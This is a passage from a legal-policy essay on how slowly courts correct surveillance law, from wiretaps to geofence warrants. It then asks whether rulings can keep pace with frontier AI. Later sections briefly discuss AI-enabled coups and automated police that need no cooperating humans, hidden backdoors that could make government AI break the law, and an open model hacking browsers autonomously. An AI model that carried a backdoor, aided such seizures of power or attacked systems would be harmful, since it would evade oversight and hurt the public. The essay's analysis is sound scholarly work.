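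Waiting also harms people. When the Supreme Court declines a case, the lower court's decision stands and the police continue the practice. Google received about 12,000 geofence warrants in 2018 and 2020 alone, any of which could have exposed bystanders. Before *Carpenter*, every federal appeals court to consider phone location records had let police get them without a warrant, and many people convicted with those records remain convicted.

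*Chatrie* comes close to testing Kerr's advice. The Supreme Court ruled ten years after the first known geofence warrant, when Google had already stopped keeping the data. In dissent, Alito criticised the ruling as both too early and too late. He quoted the Court's warning, from its 2025 TikTok ruling, that judges who rush into new technology may "embarrass the future". He also complained that the procedure was obsolete, so the answer had "scarcely any ongoing significance". Both complaints can be fair when one company controls the technology, because it may replace a system before judges think the system has settled. The majority avoided the problem by ruling on phone location records in general, so the decision still applies to other companies.

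Kerr (2022), in *The Fourth Amendment and Geofence Warrants*, believed that the trial judge's opinion of March 2022 was the first on geofence warrants by a federal judge with life tenure. Google had received its first such warrant six years earlier, and the appeals took four more years.

The table suggests that, instead of waiting, a court unsure about a new technology could require a warrant at first and relax the rule later, as the Supreme Court did in 1991 for bags in cars. The three quickest American rulings, on bank records, dialled numbers and cars, all favoured the state, and the Court has overruled none of them. The five that took between five and ten years all limited the state. Nine cases are few, and the quick ones are also the older ones, so the pattern may reflect the justices of the time more than speed. But it is plausible that early rulings in the state's favour last because,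 since *Davis*, defendants have had little to gain by attacking them, while prosecutors can ask for a looser rule whenever they have a suitable case.

### Winning without a remedy

Two decisions explain why many winners in the table gained little. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), police in Burbank, California, had searched several homes under a warrant and found drugs. Courts later held that the application, based largely on an informant's old information, had not shown probable cause. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence anyway, 6–3. Justice Byron White reasoned that the exclusionary rule exists to deter police misconduct, and that an officer who trusts a judge's warrant has usually done nothing that needs deterring. This good-faith exception does not apply if the officer misled the judge, if the judge rubber-stamped the request, if the application contained almost no facts, or if the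 warrant was so defective that no reasonable officer would have relied on it.

*Davis v. United States* (2011) extended this to searches that relied on court precedent. Police in Greenville, Alabama, arrested Willie Davis, a passenger who had given a false name, then searched the car and found a gun in his jacket. The federal appeals court covering Alabama allowed such searches at the time. While Davis was appealing, the Supreme Court narrowed the rule in another case, which made the search unconstitutional, but the justices still allowed the gun as evidence.

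According to the Congressional Research Service's *Davis v. United States*, the decision strengthened the impression that only police culpability now matters when courts decide whether to exclude evidence. The Court refused to consider whether exclusion would help the law develop. Kerr's *Fourth Amendment Remedies and Development of the Law* explains that this is especially important in Fourth Amendment law because the rules depend heavily on particular facts and new technologies. The law therefore develops through a handful of cases each year, and it needs people to bring them.

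In May 2018, Ryan Collins won his case about the motorcycle in the driveway and Terrence Byrd won one about a rental car. Carpenter won his in June. Lower courts then upheld all three men's convictions because the police had acted in good faith. Justice Stephen Breyer had warned in his *Davis* dissent that the good-faith exception would "swallow the exclusionary rule" if only culpable police conduct counted. Simple Justice (2019) reported that the Virginia Supreme Court used this warning to support its own reading of *Davis* when it upheld Collins's conviction.

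*The Reality of the Good Faith Exception* (Tokson and Gentithes, 2025) calls the exception the most substantial obstacle to a remedy. There is still a serious argument for it, because excluding reliable evidence may free a guilty person in order to punish an officer who followed the law as it stood. A ruling without a remedy also binds the police afterwards, so people arrested since 2014 benefit from *Riley* regardless of the outcome for Riley himself. The exception does harm mostly by giving defence lawyers less reason to bring the next challenge.

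The Court said in *Davis* that it might make an exception for a defendant who persuades it to overrule one of its own precedents. Chatrie's petition asked for a similar exception, but the justices agreed to hear only whether the police had violated his rights. Kerr, in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes rulings on new digital searches as optional advisory opinions. Even when the Fifth Circuit ruled against all geofence warrants, the government won the case.

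### Eight years without a case

The shortage of remedies may also slow the courts down. *The Slowing of Fourth Amendment Law, and Now Advisory Opinions* (Kerr, 2026) lists five disputes over digital technology that the Supreme Court took up between 2010 and 2018, concerning pagers, GPS trackers, phones, emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and location records. Justices often said in speeches that many more would follow, but the Court then issued no ruling in such a dispute for eight years, until *Chatrie*.

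Kerr thinks the gap is related to the lack of practical consequences. He writes that only one of the fifteen Fourth Circuit judges who reheard Chatrie's case would have kept the evidence out. A lower court that expects to admit the evidence either way can skip the hard constitutional question, as courts did in 36% of the decisions applying *Carpenter*. Appeals courts then disagree less openly, and the Supreme Court has fewer conflicts to resolve. There may be other explanations. The justices choose their cases and rarely give reasons, and eight years without a ruling could partly be chance.

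This delay differs from the one Kerr recommended in 2011, in which a court waits for a technology to settle and can meanwhile watch how people use it and choose a good case. When a court waits because defendants have little reason to argue, it may learn nothing in the meantime and may still be waiting after the technology has settled.

### When nobody can sue

When the state acted in secret, most of the delay came before courts could rule on whether its actions were legal. The NSA collected call records for almost twelve years before Snowden's leak in June 2013. Customers who sued after a newspaper report in 2006 lost because they could not prove that their phone company had taken part. After the leak gave the ACLU a court order naming its own phone company, an appeals court and Congress ended the program within two years. Britain replaced its law on bulk interception three years after the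 same leaks.

Secrecy and the rules on standing can stop a challenge before any judge considers the surveillance. In the eighteen years since Congress passed Section 702, the Supreme Court has not ruled on searches of the data collected under it. Nor has the Court ruled on government purchases of data from brokers. Letting people sue without proving they were watched does not guarantee a correction either. The European Court of Human Rights heard the five German lawyers in *Klass* on those terms and ruled against them.

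### Moving to another method

When a court restricts one surveillance method, agencies often switch to another that the ruling doesn't cover. After *Nardone* kept wiretap evidence out of federal trials, the FBI used wiretaps for intelligence and planted more microphones. After Antoine Jones won his case over a GPS tracker, prosecutors tried him again with phone records. After *Carpenter*, agencies argued that they could buy location data without a warrant. When the EU's Court of Justice struck down the European directive on data retention, governments kept their national data retention laws.

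Each substitute needs its own case, which takes more years. The table treats each device separately, so it understates the delay. In 1983, the defence lawyers in *Knotts* warned that the government's logic would let police track any citizen around the clock. A ruling that protects even two hours of phone location data came 43 years later, and it still doesn't cover licence-plate cameras or, if agencies are right, data from brokers.

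The limits still achieved something, because a substitute is often worse than the original. Plate readers, for example, track people much less effectively than phones do. Broad reasoning also makes it harder for agencies to switch to another method. Scalia's opinion in *Jones* covered only a device attached to a car, whereas Kagan wrote in *Chatrie* about ordinary use of a phone.

### Rules that outlive their reasons

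Police may still search cars without a warrant, although they can now often get one from the roadside by telephone. Kerr notes that the rule arose from a fear of criminals using cars, which people have largely forgotten. He still defends the result because it leaves police with about the same power on the road as they had before cars, when wagons were slow and open and officers seem to have been free to look into them. He admits the comparison is uncertain, since nobody appears to have challenged a wagon stop in court.

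Rules that protect suspects can also outlive their purpose. Until 1967 a warrant could authorise police to seize stolen goods, contraband and the tools of a crime, but not "mere evidence" such as letters or accounts. English courts developed this rule to stop the king's officers from seizing his opponents' papers to prove disloyalty. It did little harm to ordinary investigations, because a burglar's loot and tools were enough to convict. It became a serious obstacle once prosecutors pursued fraud, where papers may be the only evidence. The Supreme Court applied the rule to a fraud prosecution in 1921 and abandoned it 46 years later.

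That wait was easier for prosecutors than the wait after Olmstead was for people who were wiretapped, because prosecutors had been able to subpoena a company's papers without probable cause since 1906. A person whose records the police can read has no comparable way around a bad rule.

### Rights up, remedies down

Some scholars describe Fourth Amendment rights and remedies as a hydraulic system, in which strengthening one weakens the other. On this view, both serve a single compromise between the citizen and the state. They argue that when the Court gives citizens more protection in one place, it should expect to reduce protection elsewhere, and that it does better to choose where.

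In the late 1960s, the Supreme Court deliberately relaxed the Fourth Amendment's requirements when it extended the amendment to housing inspections and brief police stops in the street. For inspections, it accepted warrants based on general inspection rules, without suspicion about a particular house. For street stops, it required neither a warrant nor probable cause. *Katz*, by contrast, greatly widened the meaning of "search" but kept the demand for a warrant, which threatened to make routine police work impossible. On this account, the third-party doctrine, and the rule that police may watch whatever happens in public, were ways to reduce the protection *Katz* had added.

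The hydraulic account offers a reason why courts restore a right and then withhold the remedy, which Kerr's theory does not try to explain. But it shares a weakness with Kerr's theory, because a patient reader can usually find an offsetting change somewhere. *Leon* could be a response to the Court's earlier expansion of rights, but a simpler explanation is that five of the six justices in the majority had joined the Court since 1968 and had less sympathy for the exclusionary rule.

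The hydraulic argument is more useful as advice about surveillance of whole populations. A warrant names a suspect or a place, and a camera network that records every car targets neither. If a warrant is the only safeguard available, judges must either ban the network or declare that it is not a search and leave it unregulated. The argument supports calling the network a search and accepting other safeguards. The German Constitutional Court did something similar when it required stronger justification for more intrusive analysis.

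In the NSA's phone-records program, judges approved limits on which numbers analysts could look up, and the agency broke those limits every day for years before it told the court. Such safeguards need someone outside the agency who can check that they are followed.

### Courts or legislatures?

Kerr had argued for judicial restraint long before he named equilibrium-adjustment. In 2004 he wrote that courts should place "a thumb on the scale in favor of judicial caution" while a technology is changing, and consider leaving the main rules to legislatures. His colleague Daniel Solove answered with an essay whose title called this a "misguided call for judicial deference", and announced it in Balkinization's *The Fourth Amendment, New Technology, and Judicial Deference*.

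Kerr argued that legislatures write clearer and more complete rules, update them more easily, and understand technology better than judges, who see one dispute at a time. Solove replied that Congress had left large holes in its statutes and seldom updated them. He added that judges often misunderstand technology because they must apply an old statute to it.

The table supports Solove on speed. The four corrections by legislatures took 5, 10, 14 and 16 years, while the ten by courts had a median of 7. But Congress has been quicker to repair the Supreme Court's mistakes, counting from the decision that refused protection, although each repair was partial. It responded to *Olmstead* in six years, *Miller* in about two and a half and *Smith* in seven, while the Court twice took 39 years to limit or reverse its own ruling.

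Those three responses also weaken Kerr's claim that judicial silence invites legislation, since Congress acted after the Court had ruled. The Supreme Court has not ruled on data bought from brokers, yet the bill to restrict such purchases died in the Senate. *Jones*, *Riley* and *Carpenter* give Kerr some support, because Congress has not followed them with general laws on GPS tracking, phone searches or location records. After *Katz*, however, Congress passed a wiretap law within six months, because police needed lawful authority to keep wiretapping.

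Kerr is most persuasive on the quality of the rules. No court could have written the time limits, notices and yearly public counts of the 1968 wiretap act. But statutes can become outdated, and an appeals court, rather than Congress, finally dealt with the 1986 rule on old emails. A weak statute can also do further damage, since police who had relied on the 1994 standard could claim good faith after *Carpenter*.

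Alito returned to the argument in *Chatrie*, writing that even after *Katz* the Court had left the main responsibility for new investigative methods to legislatures and had hesitated to add rules where they had made reasonable ones. One of his examples was a state DNA collection law that limited how officials could use the samples. Courts have good reason to defer when such a law exists, but Congress had written no specific rules for geofence warrants, and the three-step procedure came from Google.

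Legislatures have moved fastest when the state was losing power. Britain's Parliament passed an emergency law to preserve its data retention three months after the Luxembourg court struck down the European directive. In the Microsoft dispute, the US government wanted emails stored in Ireland, and the Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. In March, before the justices ruled, Congress gave the government the power it had asked for.

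## Could court rulings keep pace with frontier AI?

Earlier corrections depended on several conditions. The technology stayed much the same while a case went through the courts, and judges knew roughly how much power the state had had before. Somebody could see what the state had done and sue over it. When the court ruled, officials mostly obeyed. Frontier AI makes all these conditions harder to meet, some much more than others.

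### A technology that keeps changing

The GPS tracker that police hid on a Jeep in 2005 worked much like the ones on sale when the Supreme Court ruled on its use in 2012, but language models change faster. When the Midlothian police obtained their geofence warrant in June 2019, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph but do little else. Four years later, GPT-4 could infer strangers' incomes and home cities from their Reddit comments, and the Court was still three years from ruling on the warrant.

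A product can also expand beyond its original purpose. Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, complain that Flock promised a licence plate reader but built a system that can track dissenters. By the time a judge rules on the cameras in one defendant's case, the company may have replaced the system.

In November 2026, Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Li calculated this by combining chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold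 in 2023.

The table compounds these rates over the lengths of past court delays. The last column assumes capacity doubles only every two years, far slower than anything Epoch AI has measured.

| Delay | Where it occurred | Growth at 4.6× a year | Growth at 2.5× a year | Growth at 2× every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Trial judge's ruling for Melisa Kyle on plate readers | 1.9× | 1.5× | 1.2× |
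| 3 years | Quickest first rulings by a top court | 97× | 16× | 2.8× |
| 7 years | Median first ruling by a top court | 44,000× | 610× | 11× |
| 10 years | Geofence warrants | 4.2 million× | 9,500× | 32× |

The largest figures are not forecasts, because money, electricity and factory space would run out before growth reached them. Epoch AI also expects the 4.6-fold rate to slow. But even on the slowest assumption, a court that takes seven years to rule would face a very different technology by the end.

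Growth might also slow sharply. If capacity grew 4.6-fold in the first year, 2.1-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, with each year's factor the square root of the one before, it would level off at about 21 times its starting point. A ruling in the seventh year would concern a settled technology, as Kerr recommends, but agencies would already have had more than two-thirds of the final capacity for four years.

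Falling prices also expand what an agency can afford. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Even at the slowest rate, the $50,000 profile of a city would cost about $5,600 after one year and less than $70 after three.

### Why capacity is not state power

Epoch AI's figures cover chips worldwide, most of them owned by private companies, and do not show how much of that capacity police forces or intelligence agencies use. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Together they could work more hours than all American knowledge workers now do. Slow construction of data centres could delay that. Agencies would also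 have to buy the service, connect it to their records and train people to use it, and governments are known for adopting software slowly.

Extra capacity also stops helping much with some tasks. Once a model has read every file on every resident, reading them again adds little. The agency then needs more data, or more officers to act on what it has learned. Reading a single city's text files is already cheap enough that another hundredfold increase in capacity would change less than the first one did. Growth matters most for work that is still too expensive, such as continuously interpreting video from every street or running agents that investigate each resident separately.

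Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, measures power along three dimensions: how much one party can do to another, how much of the other's life that power covers, and how many people it reaches. Extra computing capacity mainly increases the number of people a state can reach and the parts of their lives it can examine. What the state can do to each person still depends on its powers to arrest, fine, deport or withhold benefits. A thousandfold rise in capacity could therefore bring a small rise in state power, or a large one if it let an agency go from watching a few suspects to watching everybody.

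### A limit nobody wrote down

The baseline for AI surveillance is easy to describe, because agencies could once analyse only as much as their staff had time for. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, cites Project Maven, a Pentagon video-analysis program in which 20 people using AI now do work that once took 2,000. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argues that such human limits did much to restrain American presidents. In a reply, DiNapoli (2026) highlights Rozenshtein's claim that the real constraint "has always been practical, not constitutional".

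It is much harder to see how a judge could restore a limit that came from a shortage of staff. Congress has written thousands of criminal statutes, and agencies have never had enough people to enforce them all. In cases such as *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court left agencies largely free to choose which violations to pursue, because they had to allocate scarce resources. Rozenshtein imagines a president who uses a single AI system to find every person who has overstayed a visa and start proceedings against all of them. The system would use only powers that Congress had granted. But Congress set the penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore most minor cases, so total enforcement would be far harsher than what legislators voted for.

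To restore the old balance, a judge would have to order an agency to enforce the law less thoroughly. The president could answer that the Constitution requires him to execute the laws faithfully. Treating every violator alike might also look fairer than letting officers choose whom to pursue. None of the American rulings from *Olmstead* to *Chatrie* gave such an order.

*Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* helps explain the gap. In that review, Tokson finds that adjustment works best where an existing rule needs only a small change, such as extending a warrant rule to a larger space, but here there was no rule to change.

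Germany's Constitutional Court used the limits of manual police work as a baseline, so judges can do this when they review a statute. In the United States, the law review article *From Data to Decisions* argues that courts should address the same problem through the text of the Fourth Amendment, by treating what an AI infers about a person as one of that person's "effects". An agency would then need justification to acquire the inference. This would bring the analysis itself under the amendment, which existing precedent does not clearly do. However, a person may not own such an inference. Gorsuch could call the location records Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit and delete them, but people cannot edit a prediction about them in a police file.

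### Acts that nobody sees

Tokson writes in the same review that agencies that buy personal data take extraordinary steps to keep the purchases out of court documents, and that some vendors' contracts forbid government customers to mention them in legal proceedings. This secrecy explains the scarcity of court cases about purchased data at least as well as a lack of problems would, though Kerr's 2025 book treats the scarcity as a reason for little concern.

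AI can hide the state's role in other ways. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that an AI system acting online need not reveal that it works for the government. The victim of a government hack may therefore never learn whom to sue.

People do sue when an automated decision causes them a visible loss. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities. A contractor's secret algorithm cut her Medicaid funds from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to keep living in the family home. A federal court ruled for her because the contractor had disclosed neither the factors the algorithm used nor any reason for her result. The judge did not need to understand the algorithm, since the lack of explanation was itself the violation. That reasoning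 would still apply however the model changed. But it depends on a visible loss, and a resident whom a model quietly labels a likely protester would see none.

### Fewer people to refuse

The remaining condition is that officials obey. Courts have no police force of their own, so they rely on lawyers, agents and commanders to carry out their rulings. Officials have also restrained governments without a ruling, by refusing orders or by telling the public about them.

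In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Tokson (2025) argues that AI policing erodes this restraint and so pushes democracies towards authoritarian rule. A commander who wants to dominate a city by force has always needed the cooperation of many officers. A largely automated force needs far fewer, and in the extreme case one person could control it alone. Machines also do not hesitate as human soldiers can. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to take over the National Assembly, staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. Cameras, drones and software also make it cheap to watch everyone, which makes protests harder to organise.

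Tokson also describes a danger that doesn't depend on a coup. Pervasive cameras could give police probable cause against almost every resident for offenses like speeding or jaywalking. Existing law would then let officers arrest and search nearly anyone they chose, including the government's critics.

His evidence comes largely from China and other authoritarian states, where such systems serve rulers who already held power. He also cites early findings that fewer people protest after security agencies acquire AI surveillance. Governments that suppress protest in other ways may be the most eager to buy the technology, so those findings do not establish how much it contributes. American police robots still mostly patrol and carry cameras. The argument about numbers is stronger, because automation is meant to reduce the number of people a task requires.

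Other papers make similar points about armies and security services. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that a government cannot treat its people too badly if it depends on soldiers and police drawn from among them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes that traditional coups needed many conspirators, but a small group with highly advanced AI might not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who uses loyal drones and robots to put down uprisings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control, and the disobedience it allowed, with preventing nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could allow the same. It suggests that each country might be safer if it insisted that its adversaries keep humans in charge.

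If AI systems replace government employees, the most immediate loss for courts may be leaks. O'Keefe and colleagues list the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, Abu Ghraib and the Snowden disclosures among the abuses that became public because employees spoke up. The lawsuit in which an appeals court found the NSA's bulk collection of phone records unlawful depended on Snowden's leak. AI systems will not expose abuses by default, since their makers will build them to protect government secrets. Suppose each person who works on a secret program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that somebody exposes it within the year is about 86% with 2,000 staff and about 2% with 20. These odds are invented and real employees influence one another, but a smaller staff clearly makes exposure less likely.

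### AI agents that obey the law

Engineers could build some of that restraint back in. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the government's AI systems could comply with court orders automatically, report abuses to Congress or answer its subpoenas. They also point to work on "law-following AI", the idea that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the person in charge orders it.

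Using AI systems to enforce court rules could make rulings take effect faster. After a court required a warrant, an agency could stop warrantless searches everywhere by changing one system, without retraining thousands of officers. A system that enforced the secret court's rule would have blocked the NSA's forbidden daily checks of phone records from the start.

A law-abiding AI agent, however, can only follow the law as somebody has stated it. In 1941 the Justice Department held that government agents could lawfully tap phones if they did not disclose what they heard to anyone outside the government. An AI agent that followed that opinion would have tapped phones. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about the modern equivalent, legal opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that in effect immunise doubtful conduct. Much of what a model could do to a city's residents is also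 not clearly illegal, so a law-abiding agent would do it.

Someone would also have to check that the agent behaves as promised. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how the public could know that a system has no backdoor that makes it break the law under certain conditions, and whether an enemy could exploit legal limits that commanders cannot override. Law-following AI would help enforce a limit after a court had set one, but would do little to speed up the ruling.

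### When criminals gain the power

Under Kerr's theory, courts can loosen limits on the police as well as tighten them. He would let courts loosen the rules when technology greatly reduces what the police can do, as they did for cars. If AI strengthens criminals more than it strengthens the state, the theory supports fewer limits on the state.

Some evidence suggests that AI strengthens attackers. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. The model studied published security fixes and built attacks on versions that lacked them, which used to require expertise and time. The researchers ran the test offline and could not repeat it with Chrome, but they expect such attacks to increase. Epoch AI reported in October that polls in June and September had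 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who experienced cyber incidents. The polls provide little evidence about attacks on companies or public services, and none about the months since.

A government lawyer could use this evidence to make a reasonable case for looser rules. If AI agents commit fraud from thousands of accounts, investigators may have to identify the owners quickly, before they have probable cause against any of them. The lawyer could ask courts to let investigators demand account records or chatbot histories under a lower standard.

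Rozenshtein fears a broader version of the argument. In his example, a foreign state uses AI to attack the power grid, and the president invokes emergency powers to monitor all network traffic. The crisis passes in two days, but the monitoring continues. He notes that more than forty national emergencies are already in force and that courts usually defer when a president invokes one, as the Supreme Court did when it upheld wartime measures against Japanese Americans. Exceptions include the 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of steel mills.

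The theory offers a partial answer. The telephone helped both sides, and courts split the rules for it. A judge could likewise loosen limits on the state only enough to make up for the power it had lost. If hackers can break into browsers, the state may be justified in getting faster access to the records of an attack. That would not justify profiling people who have nothing to do with the attack, because the profiles would not restore the power the state lost to the hackers.

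Timing could still favour the state. The Supreme Court's quickest rulings on new technology favoured the police, and its rulings limiting them came more slowly. If courts respond to AI in the same order, they will loosen limits on the police after the first alarming AI crimes and consider the power the state has gained from AI years later.

### Ways to shorten the delay

A court could put an end date on its ruling, but it would be better to let only permissions expire and keep limits in force. An agency that wanted to go on using a system after three years would then have to return to court and describe what the system had become. The government has the lawyers and the motive to do so, whereas a private person who has lost a protection may not know it. *Kyllo* does the reverse, because its protection may lapse when thermal imagers become common, without any judge deciding that it should.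 American courts rarely put end dates on rulings, although the Supreme Court came close in 2003, when it said it expected that universities would no longer need racial preferences in 25 years. Three years is also a long time at current rates, since even at 2.5-fold a year, capacity grows 16-fold in that time.

Judges could review a system before an agency uses it. Federal courts may decide only real disputes, so Congress would have to require agencies to seek this approval, as it did for foreign intelligence wiretaps. The yearly reviews of Section 702 surveillance are a discouraging precedent. Only the government appears, and the secret court has never rejected a certification outright, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The record may look worse than it is, because the government can revise a request that judges dislike before they rule. Still, an opposing lawyer and a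 technical expert would have to take part for the review to mean much. The approval would also have to lapse whenever the agency changed the model or connected new data, or it would soon cover a system that no judge had reviewed.

Tokson proposes a looser form of early oversight. Courts should assume that police will use an AI system everywhere and aggressively, and should supervise it from the start, but need not require a warrant for each use. Once someone reports a serious crime, courts might let police search camera footage for the place or people involved, but forbid the software to generate crime reports itself. Under the proposal, police robots should never use deadly force to protect themselves, and a human operator should normally direct any robot that uses force to save a person's life. Local civilian boards could decide which crimes the systems may police.

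Tokson applies the same idea to anonymous speech in *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*. The Department of Homeland Security has sent hundreds of requests for the names behind accounts that criticised immigration agents or reported where they were. A name and address reveal little, so a test based on privacy might allow each request. He would require documented suspicion of a crime, because the danger is in making such requests routine. This compromise is a smaller step for judges than a ban, and they could adopt it early with less fear of severely hampering the police. It gives the public less protection if judges then approve whatever the police document.

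For secret programs, disclosure duties could shorten the longest part of the delay, the years before the public learns of them. An agency could publish which AI systems it uses, on what data and for what purpose, without naming its targets. Prosecutors could tell defendants whenever an AI system produced a lead, even if the trial evidence came from elsewhere. Individuals could be notified later, as they are for wiretaps, so that suspects do not destroy evidence. These duties depend on officials complying honestly, which the Justice Department failed to do when it kept quiet about leads from Section 702 surveillance. Disclosure also achieves little if the person who learns of the surveillance cannot sue or would gain nothing by winning. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore ask whether Congress should let people claim damages when federal AI violates their rights.

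Congress can speed up appeals. It sent challenges to the 2024 law on TikTok's ownership directly to an appeals court, and the Supreme Court ruled less than nine months after the president signed the law. *Chatrie* took seven years from warrant to ruling, most of it spent on the original prosecution and appeals. Even in nine months, capacity to run AI agents would grow about threefold at a rate of 4.6-fold a year. TikTok also knew exactly what the law would do to it and could afford lawyers. A special appeal route cannot help until somebody has a case, and judges who rule within months will know less about the technology's effects.

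Statutes that expire force legislators to vote. The coming expiry of Section 215 helped push Congress to end the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. Expiry has done less to limit Section 702. When Congress renewed that law in 2024, it banned FBI searches made purely to find evidence of crime, but the Foundation for American Innovation says this changed little because agents can describe most searches as also serving foreign intelligence. When the law lapsed in 2026, collection continued under a yearly order that the secret court had already approved. An expiry date works only if the activity stops on that date, and it does not limit activities that need no statute, such as buying data from brokers.

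Suppliers can write limits into contracts faster than courts or legislators can act, and Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans when no statute clearly did. But the Pentagon refused those terms, excluded the company and remained free to buy elsewhere. Models that anyone can download also weaken such limits, because an agency can run one on its own computers. According to Epoch AI, these models trail the best closed ones in hacking skills by only six to seven months, so a refusal by the leading companies might delay an agency by about that long. Companies can limit the state more effectively by changing a product's design, as Google did for geofence warrants, but this leaves the decision to an unelected company.

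### The case for and against relying on courts

A court that chooses the right principle needs to rule only once, which is the best answer to the concern that courts move too slowly to keep up with AI. Scalia wrote *Kyllo* to cover devices that did not yet exist, and the Court in *Chatrie* relied on how people use phones in general. A rule that required a judge's approval before an agency profiled people without suspicion would not become obsolete when models became a thousand times cheaper. Rules that limit quantity, such as the number of days or records, quickly become outdated as capacity grows.

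Courts also have a special reason to act when surveillance affects politics. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued that judges should generally trust elected legislatures but intervene when those in power obstruct the processes that could remove them. Katyal applies this argument to automated decisions that disadvantage minorities. It applies equally to surveillance that discourages protest, since the legislators who would have to correct it may benefit from it. AI may also help judges act faster. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the judiciary its own AI tools so that its expertise is comparable to the executive's.

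One argument against relying on courts is that most of the practices AI makes easy, such as rereading old files and analysing purchased data, can happen without anyone being prosecuted, notified or visibly harmed, so they may never reach a judge. Courts can't set limits on a practice until somebody brings a case. Even then, the government can plead secrecy or emergency, and the good-faith exception may leave a successful challenger without a remedy.

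The most serious objection is that harm done before courts rule could prevent a later correction. Courts took 39 years to reverse *Olmstead*, and many people suffered for it, but the Supreme Court could still rule against the FBI in 1967 and Congress could still investigate it in the 1970s. Elections, a free press and officials willing to talk all remained. If Tokson is right, AI policing could weaken these before a court rules, and there might then be nobody able or willing to carry out the ruling. His evidence does not establish that this would happen in an established democracy, but there is no guarantee that a mistake about a largely automated police force could be reversed as the mistake about wiretaps was. That is a reason to want limits on such a force before it exists. At that stage, judges can usually act only on a statute that requires their approval.
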